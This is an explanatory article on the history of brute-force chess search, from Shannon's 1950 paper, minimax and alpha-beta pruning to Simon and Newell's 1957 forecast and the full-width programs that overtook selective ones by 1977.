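# Brute-force search in chess: a narrow scaling success and what it shows about general AI

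## How a computer searches for a chess move

A brute-force chess program generates every legal move in the current position, every legal reply, and so on down to a chosen depth. It scores the positions at the bottom with a formula and plays the move that guarantees the best score. Programs of this type grew stronger over several decades as computers grew faster, and in 1997 one of them, IBM's Deep Blue, won a match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Forty years earlier Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of artificial intelligence research, had predicted a computer champion within ten years, but they had expected it to search more selectively. Extra computing power greatly improved brute-force programs at chess but gave Deep Blue no other skill, so people still argue over what the case shows about general artificial intelligence.

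Much of the basic design goes back to the mathematician Claude Shannon's paper *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). Shannon started from the facts that chess involves no chance apart from the draw for colours and that both players can see the whole position. Every position therefore has a definite true value, which is that White can force a win, Black can force a win, or each side can force at least a draw. In principle, a machine could find out which by listing every possible continuation to the end of the game and then working backwards.

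### The game tree

Such a listing produces a game tree. Its root is the current position, and it has a branch for each legal move. One player's turn is called a ply, a word that Marsland (1991), in *Computer Chess and Search*, credits to Arthur Samuel, who wrote an early checkers program. Chess players count White's turn and Black's together as one move, so a move is two plies. The branching factor is the average number of legal moves in a position, which is about 35 in chess.

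Shannon used a rounder figure of 30, which makes roughly a thousand possibilities for each White move with its reply. He took a typical game to last 40 moves, which gives about 10^120 lines of play from the starting position. He wrote that a machine working through one line every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move, though his own figures give about 10^106. Faster hardware makes little difference. Hsu's (2025) lecture notes, *Computer Chess Programming as told by C.E. Shannon in the year 1950*, give today's machines a speed-up of about 10^8 over Shannon's, which would still leave a search of about 10^98 years.

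A chess game starts with 32 pieces, and people have calculated chess to the end only for positions with few pieces left. The Lomonosov tables, which Kenneth Regan describes in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, hold perfect play for every position with up to seven pieces and take up 140 terabytes.

Shannon's paper already used "brute force" for programs that look a few moves ahead, stop, and estimate the value of the position, so the term never meant playing the game out. How well such a program plays depends on how deep it searches and how good its estimates are.

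### Scoring a position and choosing a move

The estimate comes from an evaluation function, a rule that scores a position without searching any further. The one that Shannon offered as an illustration comes down to three differences between the two sides:

f = m − 0.5w + 0.1v

Here m is White's material minus Black's, with a queen worth 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. w is White's number of weak pawns (doubled, backward or isolated) minus Black's, and v is White's number of legal moves minus Black's. A positive score favours White. If White is a pawn ahead but has one more isolated pawn than Black and six fewer legal moves, the score is 1 − 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, or about level. The king counts as 200 points, enough to outweigh everything else, so the formula treats losing the king as losing the game. Later programs added many more terms but kept the scale. Regan gives typical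 values of 3 to 3.5 pawns for a knight or bishop and about 5 for a rook.

To get from scores to a move, the program assumes that both sides play their best. White picks the move that leads to the highest score and Black picks the reply that leads to the lowest, which gives the procedure its name, minimax. Shannon worked an example with three White moves and three Black replies to each, in which Black's best replies hold White to +1, −7 and −6. Suppose the nine scores at the bottom of that tree are these:

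| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|
| A | +4, +1, +6 | +1 |
| B | −7, +2, +9 | −7 |
| C | +3, −6, 0 | −6 |

The highest number in the tree, +9, lies under B, but White gets it only if Black blunders. If Black replies correctly, B is worth −7. A guarantees White at least +1, so the program plays A. A deeper search repeats the same step from the bottom of the tree up to the root, taking the highest value at White's turns and the lowest at Black's.

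### Type A and Type B

Shannon gave the name Type A to a program that runs minimax over every move to a fixed depth, and he considered it a poor design. Looking three moves ahead for each side means evaluating about 10^9 positions, which would take more than 16 minutes per move even at a microsecond per position, a speed he considered very optimistic. The program would also play badly, because it would stop calculating after three moves even with a king in check. Chess masters consider far fewer positions. Shannon cited an experiment by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot in which a master, thinking aloud over a position, considered 16 lines of play and 44 positions in all.

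Shannon's alternative, Type B, follows forceful lines, such as checks and captures, until the position settles down, going at least two moves deep and at most about ten. The program also scores moves with a second function, which gives high marks to checks, captures and attacks and lower marks to quieter moves. It drops the low scorers, more strictly the deeper it goes. Since the number of lines grows a thousandfold with every full move, Shannon thought that "a little selection goes a long way".

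A program that screens moves before searching them can discard the best one. A move that leaves a piece open to capture looks terrible but is sometimes the strongest on the board, and Shannon warned that the screen must not throw such moves out. More speed can't correct this mistake, because the program never examines the discarded move. A Type A program examines every move, so it can't make this mistake within the depth it searches. Its main handicap is the amount of computation it needs, though much of that turned out to be avoidable.

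### Alpha-beta pruning

Alpha-beta pruning shortens the search by skipping moves that cannot change the result. Marsland finds the idea in print in 1958 and, following the computer scientists Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore, traces it further back to John McCarthy and his group at MIT.

With alpha-beta, the program searches the tree above from top to bottom and left to right. It scores all three replies to A and finds that A is worth +1. The first reply to B scores −7, so the program can abandon B, because the two remaining replies could only lower B's value and White already has +1 from A. The first reply to C scores +3, so C could still beat A, but the second scores −6, which rules C out, and the program never scores the third. It still chooses A at +1, after scoring six positions instead of nine. The pruned search always returns the same value as the full one, which is why people still call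 a search brute force, or full-width, when it uses alpha-beta.

Alpha-beta pruning is named after two bounds that the program carries through the tree. Alpha is the score White can already guarantee, and beta is the highest score Black has to allow White. Once the program finds that a position's score lies outside these bounds, it skips the position's remaining moves and the subtrees below them.

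How much this saves depends on the order of the moves. If the −6 had come first under C, the program would have needed to score only five positions. If it had searched B first, then C, then A, it would have scored all nine, because each new move would have looked better than the one before.

With b legal moves in every position and a depth of d plies, plain minimax scores b^d positions. Knuth and Moore proved that alpha-beta, when it tries the best move first everywhere, scores

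b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1

where the brackets round half the depth up and down. For even d that is b^(d/2) + b^(d/2) − 1. The small tree shows where the formula comes from. To prove that White can get at least +1, the program must check move A against all three replies. To prove that White can get no more than +1, it needs one good Black reply to each of White's three moves. That makes three positions and three more, and the position after A and Black's best reply belongs to both sets, so the total is five. In a deeper tree each of these proofs takes in every move at one player's turns and a single move at the other's. Only half of the plies multiply the work.

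| Depth in plies | Positions without pruning (b = 35) | Positions with perfectly ordered alpha-beta |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 69 |
| 4 | 1,500,625 | 2,449 |
| 6 | 1,838,265,625 | 85,749 |
| 8 | 2,251,875,390,625 | 3,001,249 |

The pruned search to eight plies evaluates only about twice as many positions as the unpruned search to four. Shannon's estimate of 16 minutes for a six-ply search assumed no pruning. With 30 moves in each position and perfect move ordering, pruning reduces that search from 729 million positions to 53,999, which would take about a twentieth of a second at the speed he assumed.

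No program orders its moves perfectly, since a program that knew the best move in advance would not need to search, but good programs come close. They search to one ply, then two, then three, and start each round with the best moves from the round before, a technique called iterative deepening. They also try a move early if it has refuted another move elsewhere in the tree. In *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?*, Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues (1994) measured three tournament programs, one each for chess, checkers and Othello. At deeply searched positions, the first move tried accounted for more than 90 to 95 percent of the cutoffs. The paper also collects reports of chess programs' total search effort, which was 2.2 times the theoretical minimum for Belle, 1.5 times for Hitech and 1.2 times for Zugzwang.

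Those ratios make the programs look a little more efficient than they are. Plaat and colleagues found that searches to an odd number of plies look more efficient than searches to an even number. They also pointed out that the usual minimum is not the true minimum, because a different refuting move might have needed a smaller tree. But programs can save work by storing their results in a table, because different orders of the same moves often lead to the same position, which then need not be searched twice. For chess at nine plies, this cut the minimal tree by a factor of four.

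Pruning slows the growth of the tree but does not stop it. Regan puts the effective branching factor at about 6 when a program relies only on good cutoffs, which is close to the square root of 35. Each further ply then takes about six times as much work as the last, so a program needs a computer about six times as fast to search one ply deeper in the same time.

### The horizon effect

Stopping at a fixed depth also causes a kind of blunder that Hans Berliner named the horizon effect in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (1973). Berliner, a former world correspondence chess champion who had turned to computer science, argued in the paper that nobody could extend the leading programs of the day to master level, a claim that proved wrong in the 1980s.

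*Darkness on the Horizon (1)* (Friedel, 2020) retells an example of the horizon effect from Berliner's doctoral thesis. Black's pawns have trapped a white bishop, and White cannot save it. A program that searches three plies finds that if the bishop retreats, a pawn advance wins it. The program then tries a pawn sacrifice, in which White offers the pawn, Black takes it, and the bishop retreats. The search ends there with the bishop still on the board, so the evaluation function counts only the loss of a pawn, and the program plays the sacrifice. On its next turn the bishop is still trapped, and the search finds another way to delay the loss, this time by giving up a rook for a bishop.

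Searching deeper pushes the horizon back but does not remove the problem. Marsland describes a position in which Black is bound to lose the queen to a bishop. Black can push four pawns, one after another, into the bishop's path, and the bishop captures each of them. An eight-ply search stops after the fourth capture, when Black has lost four pawns and the queen appears safe.

The usual remedy is quiescence search. Shannon had already seen the need for something like it, because halfway through an exchange of queens one side is briefly a queen ahead, and a score taken then is misleading. When a program with quiescence search reaches the bottom of its full-width search, it continues with only captures, or captures and replies to checks, until the exchanges are finished, and then applies the evaluation function. At each step the side to move may also decline to capture and accept the current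 score, because the rules seldom force a capture. The full-width programs thus added one part of Shannon's Type B strategy, letting positions settle before scoring them, to a Type A search, but did not adopt his proposal to screen moves.

Quiescence search helps only with the kinds of move it includes. The program in Friedel's account goes wrong because its captures-only search skips the quiet pawn advance that wins the trapped bishop. Programmers therefore added search extensions, which are extra plies for checks or for a single move that the evaluation depends on. Because of these extensions, chess programs often report their depth as two numbers, one for the nominal search and one for the longest extended line. In 1991 Marsland still listed the horizon effect as an unresolved defect in every program, though it was less pronounced in those with better-informed quiescence search.

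### Measuring strength

Chess has an unusually good yardstick for deciding whether any of this makes a program play better. The Elo rating system turns the difference between two players' ratings into an expected score, with a win counting 1 and a draw one half. For a player whose rating exceeds the opponent's by D points,

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. A 200-point lead raises the stronger player's expected score to 1 / (1 + 0.316), or about 0.76, and a 400-point lead raises it to about 0.91. Only the gap matters, so a player rated 1400 has the same expected score against one rated 1200 as a player rated 2700 has against one rated 2500.

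A player's rating changes when their results differ from their expected score. Under the regulations of the international chess federation, FIDE (2023), a player whose rating has ever reached 2400 gains or loses ten times the difference between the actual and the expected score. A player rated 2500 has an expected score of 0.24 against one rated 2700, so a win earns 7.6 points. Expected scores are slightly too high for favourites. In 836 games with a gap of exactly 400 points, the higher-rated players scored 88.2 percent, according to ChessBase's *The Elo rating system*.

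On the FIDE scale, Regan writes, 2200 is the informal threshold for a master, 2400 the requirement for the title of International Master and 2500 the requirement for grandmaster. World champions are rated about 300 points above a new grandmaster. Bobby Fischer's best rating was 2785, Kasparov's was 2851, and Magnus Carlsen reached 2882 in 2014. By the formula, Kasparov at his peak would expect to score about 88 percent against a player who had just reached 2500. Chess programs are now rated far above 3000.

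The accuracy of a rating depends on the games used to calculate it, and the ratings of separate groups of players drift apart, as FIDE's and the United States federation's have. The designers of the early chess machines got few games against strong human players, so they often had to estimate a new machine's rating on the human scale before it had played any rated humans.

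## The 1957 prediction of a computer champion and what it rested on

On 14 November 1957, Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would become chess champion, in a speech at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He could not have extrapolated from past ratings, because no chess program had one yet. The journal *Operations Research* printed the speech early the next year as Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), since the two men had worked out the content together.

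They predicted that within ten years:

1. a digital computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing;
2. a digital computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem;
3. a digital computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value;
4. most psychological theories would be computer programs, or "qualitative statements" about what such programs are like.

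In a passage of the speech that the economics blog Conversable Economist reprints, Simon made a much broader claim than his four predictions. He told his audience that machines that think, learn and create already existed, and that the range of problems they could handle would grow until it matched the range of the human mind. He gave the four predictions ten years, but his timeframe for this broader claim was only "a visible future".

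### Well-structured and ill-structured problems

Operations research applies mathematics to the running of organisations, and Simon told its practitioners that they had so far helped the production-scheduling clerk more than the vice-president. He explained this by distinguishing well-structured problems from ill-structured ones. A problem is well-structured if someone can state it explicitly and in numbers and solve it with a known, feasible method of calculation. All others are ill-structured.

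A problem can fail the test in several ways. Its essential variables may be words, as when an executive drafts a sick-leave policy. Its goal may be vague, as when someone judges the quality of a school system. Or nobody may have a workable procedure for solving it, which Simon thought was true of most practical problems. Managers used judgment and intuition on all such problems, which he thought included most of their important decisions.

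Chess is an odd case under this definition because its rules are exact and its goal, checkmate, is clearly defined. It counts as ill-structured only because the known method, listing every continuation to the end of the game, is not feasible. Feasibility depends partly on the computer, so a much faster machine might at least get close to good answers in chess with a crude method, but it would not settle what a public relations department is trying to achieve. Simon and Newell nevertheless put both difficulties in one class and expected the same remedy to work on both.

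Simon's remedy was heuristic programming, which uses rules of thumb to steer a search towards likely answers without guaranteeing that it will find one. He said that researchers were working out how people solve ill-structured problems and had begun to write programs that did the same. Intuition, insight and learning no longer belonged to humans alone, he said, because programmers could give them to "any large high-speed computer". He evidently thought that the machines of 1957 were good enough and lacked only the right programs. He based the ten-year dates on the work already done and the pace of research, not on faster computers.

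### The programs that existed

Simon warned the audience that successful heuristic programs were "still very few". Oliver Selfridge and Gerald Dinneen had a program that learned to tell the letter O from the letter A. A computer at the University of Illinois composed music in the counterpoint of Palestrina, and another machine designed small electric motors to customers' specifications. One computer played a fair game of checkers, and several others could play rudimentary chess.

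The best-documented example was the Logic Theorist, which Newell and Simon had written with Cliff Shaw, a programmer at the RAND Corporation. It looked for proofs in logic by trial and error, using heuristics to choose what to try next. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) reports that it proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and the forecast's most persistent early critic, pointed out that the logician Hao Wang had written a program without heuristics that proved all 52 in less than five minutes. The theorems came from a part of logic in which a mechanical test always gives the answer, so the problem was well-structured by Simon and Newell's own definition.

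They had less evidence for chess. In 1955 Newell had surveyed the game's difficulties and proposed mechanisms for handling them, but he judged the mechanisms so complicated that nobody could predict whether they would work. A year later a group at Los Alamos had a small brute-force program playing on a six-by-six board. It searched all moves to a depth of four plies and beat a beginner.

In 1957, Alex Bernstein of IBM had a program playing on the full board. It looked four plies ahead but considered only seven plausible moves in each position, so it scored at most 7^4 = 2,401 positions, compared with about 1.5 million in an unpruned search of every move. According to the Computer History Museum's photograph caption *IBM programmer Alex Bernstein* (1958), the program took about eight minutes over each move, and Bernstein entered his moves with switches on the computer's front panel. Newell,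 Shaw and Simon called its two recorded games "passable amateur" play.

### The Newell-Shaw-Simon program

Their own chess program was the one that embodied the theory. Rushton and Marsland (1973), in *Current Chess Programs*, describe a design built around goals, that is, features of the game worth pursuing, such as keeping material level or controlling the centre. Each goal had its own procedures for proposing moves, for scoring positions and for analysing a proposed move. The program chose a move roughly as follows:

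1. A preliminary routine looked at the position, picked the goals that mattered in it and put them in order of importance.
2. Each chosen goal proposed moves that served it. If an opponent's piece attacked a knight, for instance, the material goal might propose a move that defended the knight.
3. The program followed each proposed move forward. It scored a position only when that position was "dead", or settled, for every goal. Wherever a goal still had something at stake, that goal proposed further moves and the analysis went on.
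4. If a move's value passed a preset threshold, the program played it without looking for a better one. If no move did, it played the best one it had found.

The program therefore had a positive reason for every move it examined, which made its play resemble a human's, as its designers wanted. But if no goal proposed the winning move, the program never examined it. Shannon had seen that any screening of moves carries this risk.

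It was also slow. The designers had written it in a high-level language for RAND's Johnniac computer, and in 1958 they estimated that it would take one to ten hours per move. Simon forecast a computer champion while this program was unfinished. Dreyfus points out that the paper on it, published almost a year after the speech, still described it as "not yet fully debugged", and much of the evidence for its good opening play came from people working through its rules by hand. In October 1960 a ten-year-old novice beat it in 35 moves. That game is weak evidence against the method, since by Rushton and Marsland's account the designers never completed the program, but the evidence for the forecast was no stronger.

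Hans Berliner, the correspondence champion who later named the horizon effect, had read the reports on the program and recalled laughing at the prediction at the time because he "knew too much about chess". In his recollection, which the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* reprints, he mentions that the program had never played a tournament game and showed serious weaknesses in its games against supposed champions of one thing or another. Dreyfus, however, cites a Russian cyberneticist who called ten years a conservative estimate.

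### From chess to general intelligence

The three designers described their program in *Chess-Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity* (1958) and explained why a chess program mattered. They argued that chess is too complex for either player to understand completely, and that two centuries of close study had not exhausted it. They wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have penetrated to "the core of human intellectual endeavor".

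The argument is that people need planning, judgment and an eye for what matters to play chess well, and they use the same abilities in most other intellectual work, so a machine that plays well must have these abilities too. Its builders should then be able to apply them to other problems. This assumes, without proof, that general thinking is the only way to play good chess. People think when they multiply two long numbers, for example, but a pocket calculator gets the same answer without understanding what the numbers are for.

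Newell, Shaw and Simon allowed that someone might find a trick for chess, a device as unlike human thinking as the wheel is unlike the leg, that would play superbly and teach nothing about the mind. They saw no such device in prospect. That was a fair reading of the evidence in 1958, since Shannon had already rejected the obvious candidate, full-width search, as far too slow. But it was a judgment about the computers and programs of the day, and their inference from strong chess to an understanding of the mind depended on it.

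Newell and Simon (1964), in *An Example of Human Chess Play in Light of Chess Playing Programs*, gave a better reason to expect that progress in chess would carry over to other problems. They observed that a chess program keeps all its chess knowledge in a few replaceable parts, such as the rules for proposing moves and scoring positions. The scheme around those parts is general, and programs for checkers and theorem proving used much the same scheme. Success at chess would then count in favour of a method that already worked elsewhere. Their example was a program that looked for forced checkmates, mainly by trying first the moves that left the opponent the fewest replies. In one position it found a mate eight moves deep after examining only 52 branches. This argument does not depend on the claim that only general thinking can play chess, but it does require the winning machine to use heuristic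 search. If a machine became champion some other way, the first prediction would come true without supporting the theory.

The same paper contains evidence that the theory was missing something important about human players. Players studying a position for up to fifteen minutes seemed to consider no more than about a hundred positions. Chess programs considered anywhere from about 50 to about 800,000, and Newell and Simon accepted that a program searching thousands was almost certainly working quite differently from a person. Adriaan de Groot's findings were a bigger problem for a theory based on search. He had tried and failed to tell strong players from weak ones by measures such as the number of positions they examined. He succeeded with a test of perception, in which players saw a position for three to seven seconds and then set it up from memory. Grandmasters did this perfectly, and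 weaker players did markedly worse. Newell and Simon called perception a "possibly important" aspect of play but left it aside because the player they were studying had given them no direct evidence about it.

In a draft memo at MIT, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, the mathematician Seymour Papert (1968) warned people not to assume that their impression of how their own minds work tells them how a machine has to work to get the same result. He was defending Simon against Dreyfus, but the warning counts equally against the 1958 inference. If a machine can reach the human result by another route, then good chess is poor evidence of human-like thought. Papert also complained that Dreyfus judged all possible computers by the "puny machines" of the first decade and never asked what a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do. Simon had not argued from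 greater capacity either, although that is how a computer eventually won.

### What became of the four predictions

Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, thirty years after the predicted date, in a match that was not for the world title. It used the kind of search that Newell and Simon were still arguing against in 1975.

The mathematical prediction also failed within the ten years it allowed. Herbert Gelernter, who had written a program that proved school geometry theorems, wrote in 1960 that few experts would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years. No machine had done so by 1963. Some commentators also credited programs with more than they had done. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby praised Gelernter's program for finding a new proof that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. Dreyfus traced the proof back to Pappus, around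 the year 300. According to Papert, Marvin Minsky had arrived at it in 1956 by working through a set of rules by hand, without a program.

A clear success came in 1996, when a program written by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since the 1930s. A mathematician had posed the problem, so a reader could still dispute the success if "discover" includes thinking up the theorem. On the ordinary reading, the prediction came true 29 years late.

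It is harder to say when the music prediction came true, because Simon never said which critics he meant or how many had to agree. He told the 1957 audience that a competent judge already found the Illinois computer's music aesthetically interesting. By the 1990s, a program by the composer David Cope could imitate Bach well enough to fool an audience, though that is not quite the same as winning critics' esteem.

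The psychology prediction has not come true as worded. Many psychologists came to describe the mind as an information processor, and some write their theories as programs, but most theories in the field are still verbal or statistical. The phrase about "qualitative statements" is loose enough that a determined defender could count many of these theories as fulfilling the prediction.

In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon repeated the speech's predictions about theorems and music and added that "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs would be needed. Dreyfus accused Simon of then keeping quiet about the chess program's failures and of hinting, in a 1962 article on checkmating combinations, that a computer champion was close. Papert's reply to this charge is convincing. The article reported how people did when they followed a set of rules for finding checkmates, and four months later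 Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote that the existing chess programs, including their own, were mediocre.

Simon was still defending the forecast after Deep Blue's win. In September 1998 the computer scientist William Rapaport wrote to ask him for its source. In their exchange (Rapaport and Simon 1998), Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that in the equivalent position he would make them again for the same reasons. He did not say how he judged their success. The predictions did badly on dates, and the reasons behind the chess prediction did worse, because heuristic programs that imitated human problem solving did not produce the champion.

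Berliner recalled that when he raised the prediction in later years, Simon would defend it differently, saying that science needs such forecasts because they motivate a field to pursue important goals, and mentioning Leonardo's drawings of human flight. Simon may have been partly right, since Carnegie Mellon, where he taught, became a centre of computer chess. But a forecast can inspire effort even if its reasoning is unsound, so the eventual victory of a chess machine cannot vindicate the theory of thinking from which Simon and Newell derived their prediction.

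## Selective programs miss the deadline and full-width search takes over, 1958 to 1977

Simon's ten-year deadline passed in November 1967. The strongest chess program then was Mac Hack, which Richard Greenblatt had written at MIT, and it played like a weak club player. Like most serious programs before it, Mac Hack screened moves and searched only the promising ones. In 1973 the leading American programmers gave up screening and switched to full-width search, which Shannon had thought hopeless. By 1977 their program was beating good club players.

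### Why programmers screened moves

Bernstein's program of 1957 scored at most 2,401 positions in about eight minutes, or about five per second. At that speed, an unpruned full-width search to the same four plies would have taken about three and a half days per move. Alpha-beta with perfect move ordering would have cut the work to 2,449 positions, about as many as Bernstein's program scored, but alpha-beta was only just appearing in print and nobody yet had a good way to order the moves. Discarding most moves looked like the only way to see more than a ply or two ahead, and it resembled what strong players seemed to do.

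The part of the program that did the discarding was the plausible-move generator. In each position it worked roughly like this:

1. It listed the legal moves.
2. It gave each move a score from rules of thumb, which might favour captures, checks or moves towards the centre. Greenblatt, a good player himself, put about fifty such rules into Mac Hack, according to Computer History Museum's *Getting Going*.
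3. It kept the highest scorers, up to a fixed number, and deleted the rest.
4. The program then played each surviving move in turn and ran the generator again on the opponent's replies.

Most programs considered fewer moves per position the deeper they searched. The widths below come from Chess Programming Wiki's *Type B Strategy*. Alan Kotok and other MIT students built the Kotok-McCarthy program from John McCarthy's research and finished it in 1962.

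| Program | Moves kept at each ply | Lines searched, at most | Lines in a full-width tree of that depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein | 7, 7, 7, 7 | 2,401 | 1.5 million |
| Kotok-McCarthy | 4, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 48 | 2.25 trillion |
| Mac Hack | 15, 15, 9, 9, 7 | 127,575 | 52.5 million |

A selective program can lose a game by discarding one move. Suppose Mac Hack is considering a queen move that wins a pawn, and the opponent's only good reply is a quiet bishop retreat that traps the queen. The move generator keeps 15 replies and ranks the retreat sixteenth, so Mac Hack never searches it. Every reply it does search leaves it a pawn ahead, so it takes the pawn, the opponent retreats the bishop, and Mac Hack loses its queen.

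The generator also has to be right on every move of the game. Laramée, in *Chess Programming Part III* (2000), calculates that if the best move survives the screening 95 percent of the time, the chance that it survives throughout a 40-move game is 0.95^40, or less than 13 percent. Even at 99 percent accuracy, the program discards the best move at least once in about a third of its games. This calculation is a little harsh, since many positions have several adequate moves and missing the best one may do no harm. But it also leaves out the thousands of positions inside the tree where the same generator runs. Berliner and McConnell (1994), in *B\* Probability Based Search*, explain that this kind of pruning often failed in positions that needed a good defence, because useful defensive moves have no common features that a programmer can specify.

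### Mac Hack and two challenges

Mac Hack entered its first tournament, the Massachusetts Amateur Championship, in January 1967. It lost four games, drew one and received a provisional rating of 1239. A report from the time, reprinted in Chess for All Ages (2017), described it as a beginner that could produce "a couple of pretty combinations" but was very weak in the endgame. It improved quickly. In *R68-23 The Greenblatt Chess Program*, Kuck (1968) wrote that it had won the Class D trophy at a Massachusetts amateur tournament and was the first program to play a creditable amateur tournament game. In a summary quoted by ChessBase, Greenblatt listed its best results as a draw with a player rated 1880 and a win over one rated 1720.

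Its rating settled at about 1440, according to *HITECH Becomes First Computer Senior Master* (1988), a magazine report on a later chess machine. By the Elo formula, a 1440 player can expect to score about one point in 80 games against a master rated 2200. The world champion was several hundred points stronger than such a master. Judging by the evidence from 1967, the forecast was far off.

Mac Hack did beat the forecast's best-known critic, Hubert Dreyfus, in 1967. Dreyfus had written that as late as 1965 no program could beat even an amateur, though according to the Computer History Museum, the Kotok program was beating amateurs by 1962. *The chess game "Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ" (1967) annotated* (2017) gives the moves and notes that Dreyfus called himself a rank amateur.

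The loss embarrassed Dreyfus but did little to weaken his argument. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* he had claimed that a good player first notices a promising part of the board and only then counts out the moves, and that programs could do only the counting. This account of human players fits de Groot's findings about perception rather well. Dreyfus was wrong about how far counting alone could take a machine, but a single game against a rank amateur could not settle that question.

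Another challenge came in August 1968, at an artificial intelligence conference in Edinburgh. David Levy, the Scottish champion, beat John McCarthy in a friendly game at a party, and McCarthy replied that a program would beat Levy within ten years. Levy recalls in *The Levy Bet*, in Levy and Newborn (1982), that he offered £500 that it would not. Their host, Donald Michie, took half of McCarthy's side of the bet. Levy says in *The History of Computer Chess Part 5* that he was earning £895 a year, "but I was so confident". Seymour Papert, who had defended Simon against Dreyfus, later joined the bet against Levy.

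### The 1973 rewrite

The first program to seriously challenge Levy came from Northwestern University. According to Chess Programming Wiki's *Chess (Program)*, engineering students Larry Atkin and Keith Gorlen started it in their spare time in 1968, and David Slate, a graduate student in physics, joined them the next year. Versions up to Chess 3.6 used a plausible-move generator and won the first three United States computer championships, from 1970 to 1972, without losing a game. Although this approach was winning, Slate and Atkin wrote a new program for 1973, Chess 4.0, that searched every legal move.

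According to Laramée, Slate and Atkin stopped selecting moves because selection took too much time. A good generator has to analyse each position in detail before it can rank the moves, and skipping that analysis saved enough time to search all of them.

The claim is surprising because the selective tree is so much smaller. With perfect alpha-beta ordering at five plies, a search using Mac Hack's widths examines 1,079 positions, while a full-width search examines 44,099, about 40 times as many. Each extra ply multiplies a well-ordered program's work by about six, so the selective program should be able to search about two plies deeper unless the full-width program examines positions much faster.

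Full-width programs were much faster. In a working paper accompanying ACM's *Fourth United States Computer Chess Championship* (1973), Richard Cichelli compared the leading selective programs with Tech, a deliberately simple brute-force program by James Gillogly. Tech counted only material at the end of each line, spent less than 5 percent of its time on chess knowledge and scored up to 500,000 positions per search. Chess 3.6 and Mac Hack scored fewer than 20,000.

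Dropping the generator also made mistakes less serious. Full-width programs still use rules of thumb to guess which moves are good, but only to decide the search order. A wrong guess wastes some time, whereas in a selective program it may lose the game. Blitz, another American program, began by discarding moves but later switched to full width because, according to Marsland, the time saved was often not worth the risk.

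### Three ways to make full width affordable

Slate and Atkin relied on three techniques that together improve the order of the moves and save repeated work.

In iterative deepening, the program repeats its search one ply deeper each time until its time runs out, beginning each round with the best line from the previous one. If each round takes six times as long as the one before, all the earlier rounds together add only about 20 percent (1/6 + 1/36 + 1/216 + ...) to the time of the final round. Better move ordering usually saves more time than that. The program also always has a move ready, so it can stop at any point.

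**The transposition table.** If White plans two independent moves and Black plans two independent replies, four sequences arrive at one position, and a plain search would analyse it four times. To avoid this, the program does the following:

1. It computes a number that acts as a fingerprint of the position and looks it up in a large table in memory.
2. If the table has an entry from a search at least as deep as the one now required, the program can often use the stored value and skip the whole subtree.
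3. If the stored search was too shallow, the program searches again but tries the stored best move first.
4. When it finishes, it saves the value, the best move and the depth of the search.

Each entry in a transposition table takes only about ten bytes (Marsland, 1997, *The Anatomy of Chess Programs*). The table helps most in endgames, where few pieces remain and most sequences lead back to positions already stored. Mac Hack, a selective program, had used such a table in 1967, but a full-width program visits many more positions and so has more repetition to remove.

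Suppose Black threatens checkmate with a queen move. White has perhaps 35 moves, and 30 of them do nothing about the threat, so the queen move refutes all 30. Once it has refuted one of them, the program adds it to a short list of "killer moves" for that depth and tries it first against the others. The program then has to search only one reply to reject each remaining useless move, when with an unlucky ordering it might have searched dozens.

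The techniques reinforce one another. One round of iterative deepening stores best moves in the table, so the next round has a good first move to try in most positions near the root. When the table has no move for a position, the program tries captures and killer moves first.

Chess 4.5 tried captures early because a refutation is very often a capture, and it could generate captures separately from other moves. According to Laramée, it kept two maps for each square, one showing which squares the piece there attacked and the other showing which pieces attacked that square. To find moves that took the black queen, it looked up the attackers of the queen's square. If a capture caused a cutoff, the program never generated the remaining moves. Chess 4.6 (1977) could also compute during the opponent's turn by guessing the likely move and starting on a reply.

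### Results against people

The new program, Chess 4.0, did not dominate at once. It kept the American title in 1973, but in 1974 it came second at the first world computer championship, where it lost to a selective program called Chaos. Kaissa, a full-width program from Moscow, won the championship. Chess 4.0 also lost its American title later that year.

Tests against people began in October 1975, when Levy played a simultaneous exhibition against the programs at the American championship in Minneapolis. He won ten games and drew two. Newborn's *Summary of the ACM Sixth U.S. Computer Chess Championship* reports that one draw was with Chess 4.4 and that Levy was probably losing when the game ended.

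In July 1976 the program entered the Class B section of a tournament in California, running on a faster computer. Frey, in *CHESS 4.5*, calls it the same version that had played in Minneapolis. It won all five games against people rated between 1693 and 1784. Frey writes that nobody was more surprised than Slate and Atkin, who had thought it was about Class C, and that one opponent called it the strongest 1572 player he had ever seen. By the Elo formula, a 1572 player would expect to score about 27 percent against opponents rated around 1740, and so would have at most about a one in 600 chance of winning all five games.

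In February 1977, Chess 4.5 won the Minnesota Open against human players rated up to about 2000. Charles Fenner, rated 2016, offered the program a draw after 24 moves. It declined and won eight moves later.

It did even better at speed chess, in which the person had five minutes for the game and the machine averaged about five seconds a move. In September 1977 Chess 4.6 beat Michael Stean, a grandmaster rated 2485. Stean complained about "the damned computer" when it won a pawn, and sixteen moves later he called it a genius. Speed chess results overstate a machine's strength, because people short of time miss tactics and a full-width search misses none within its depth.

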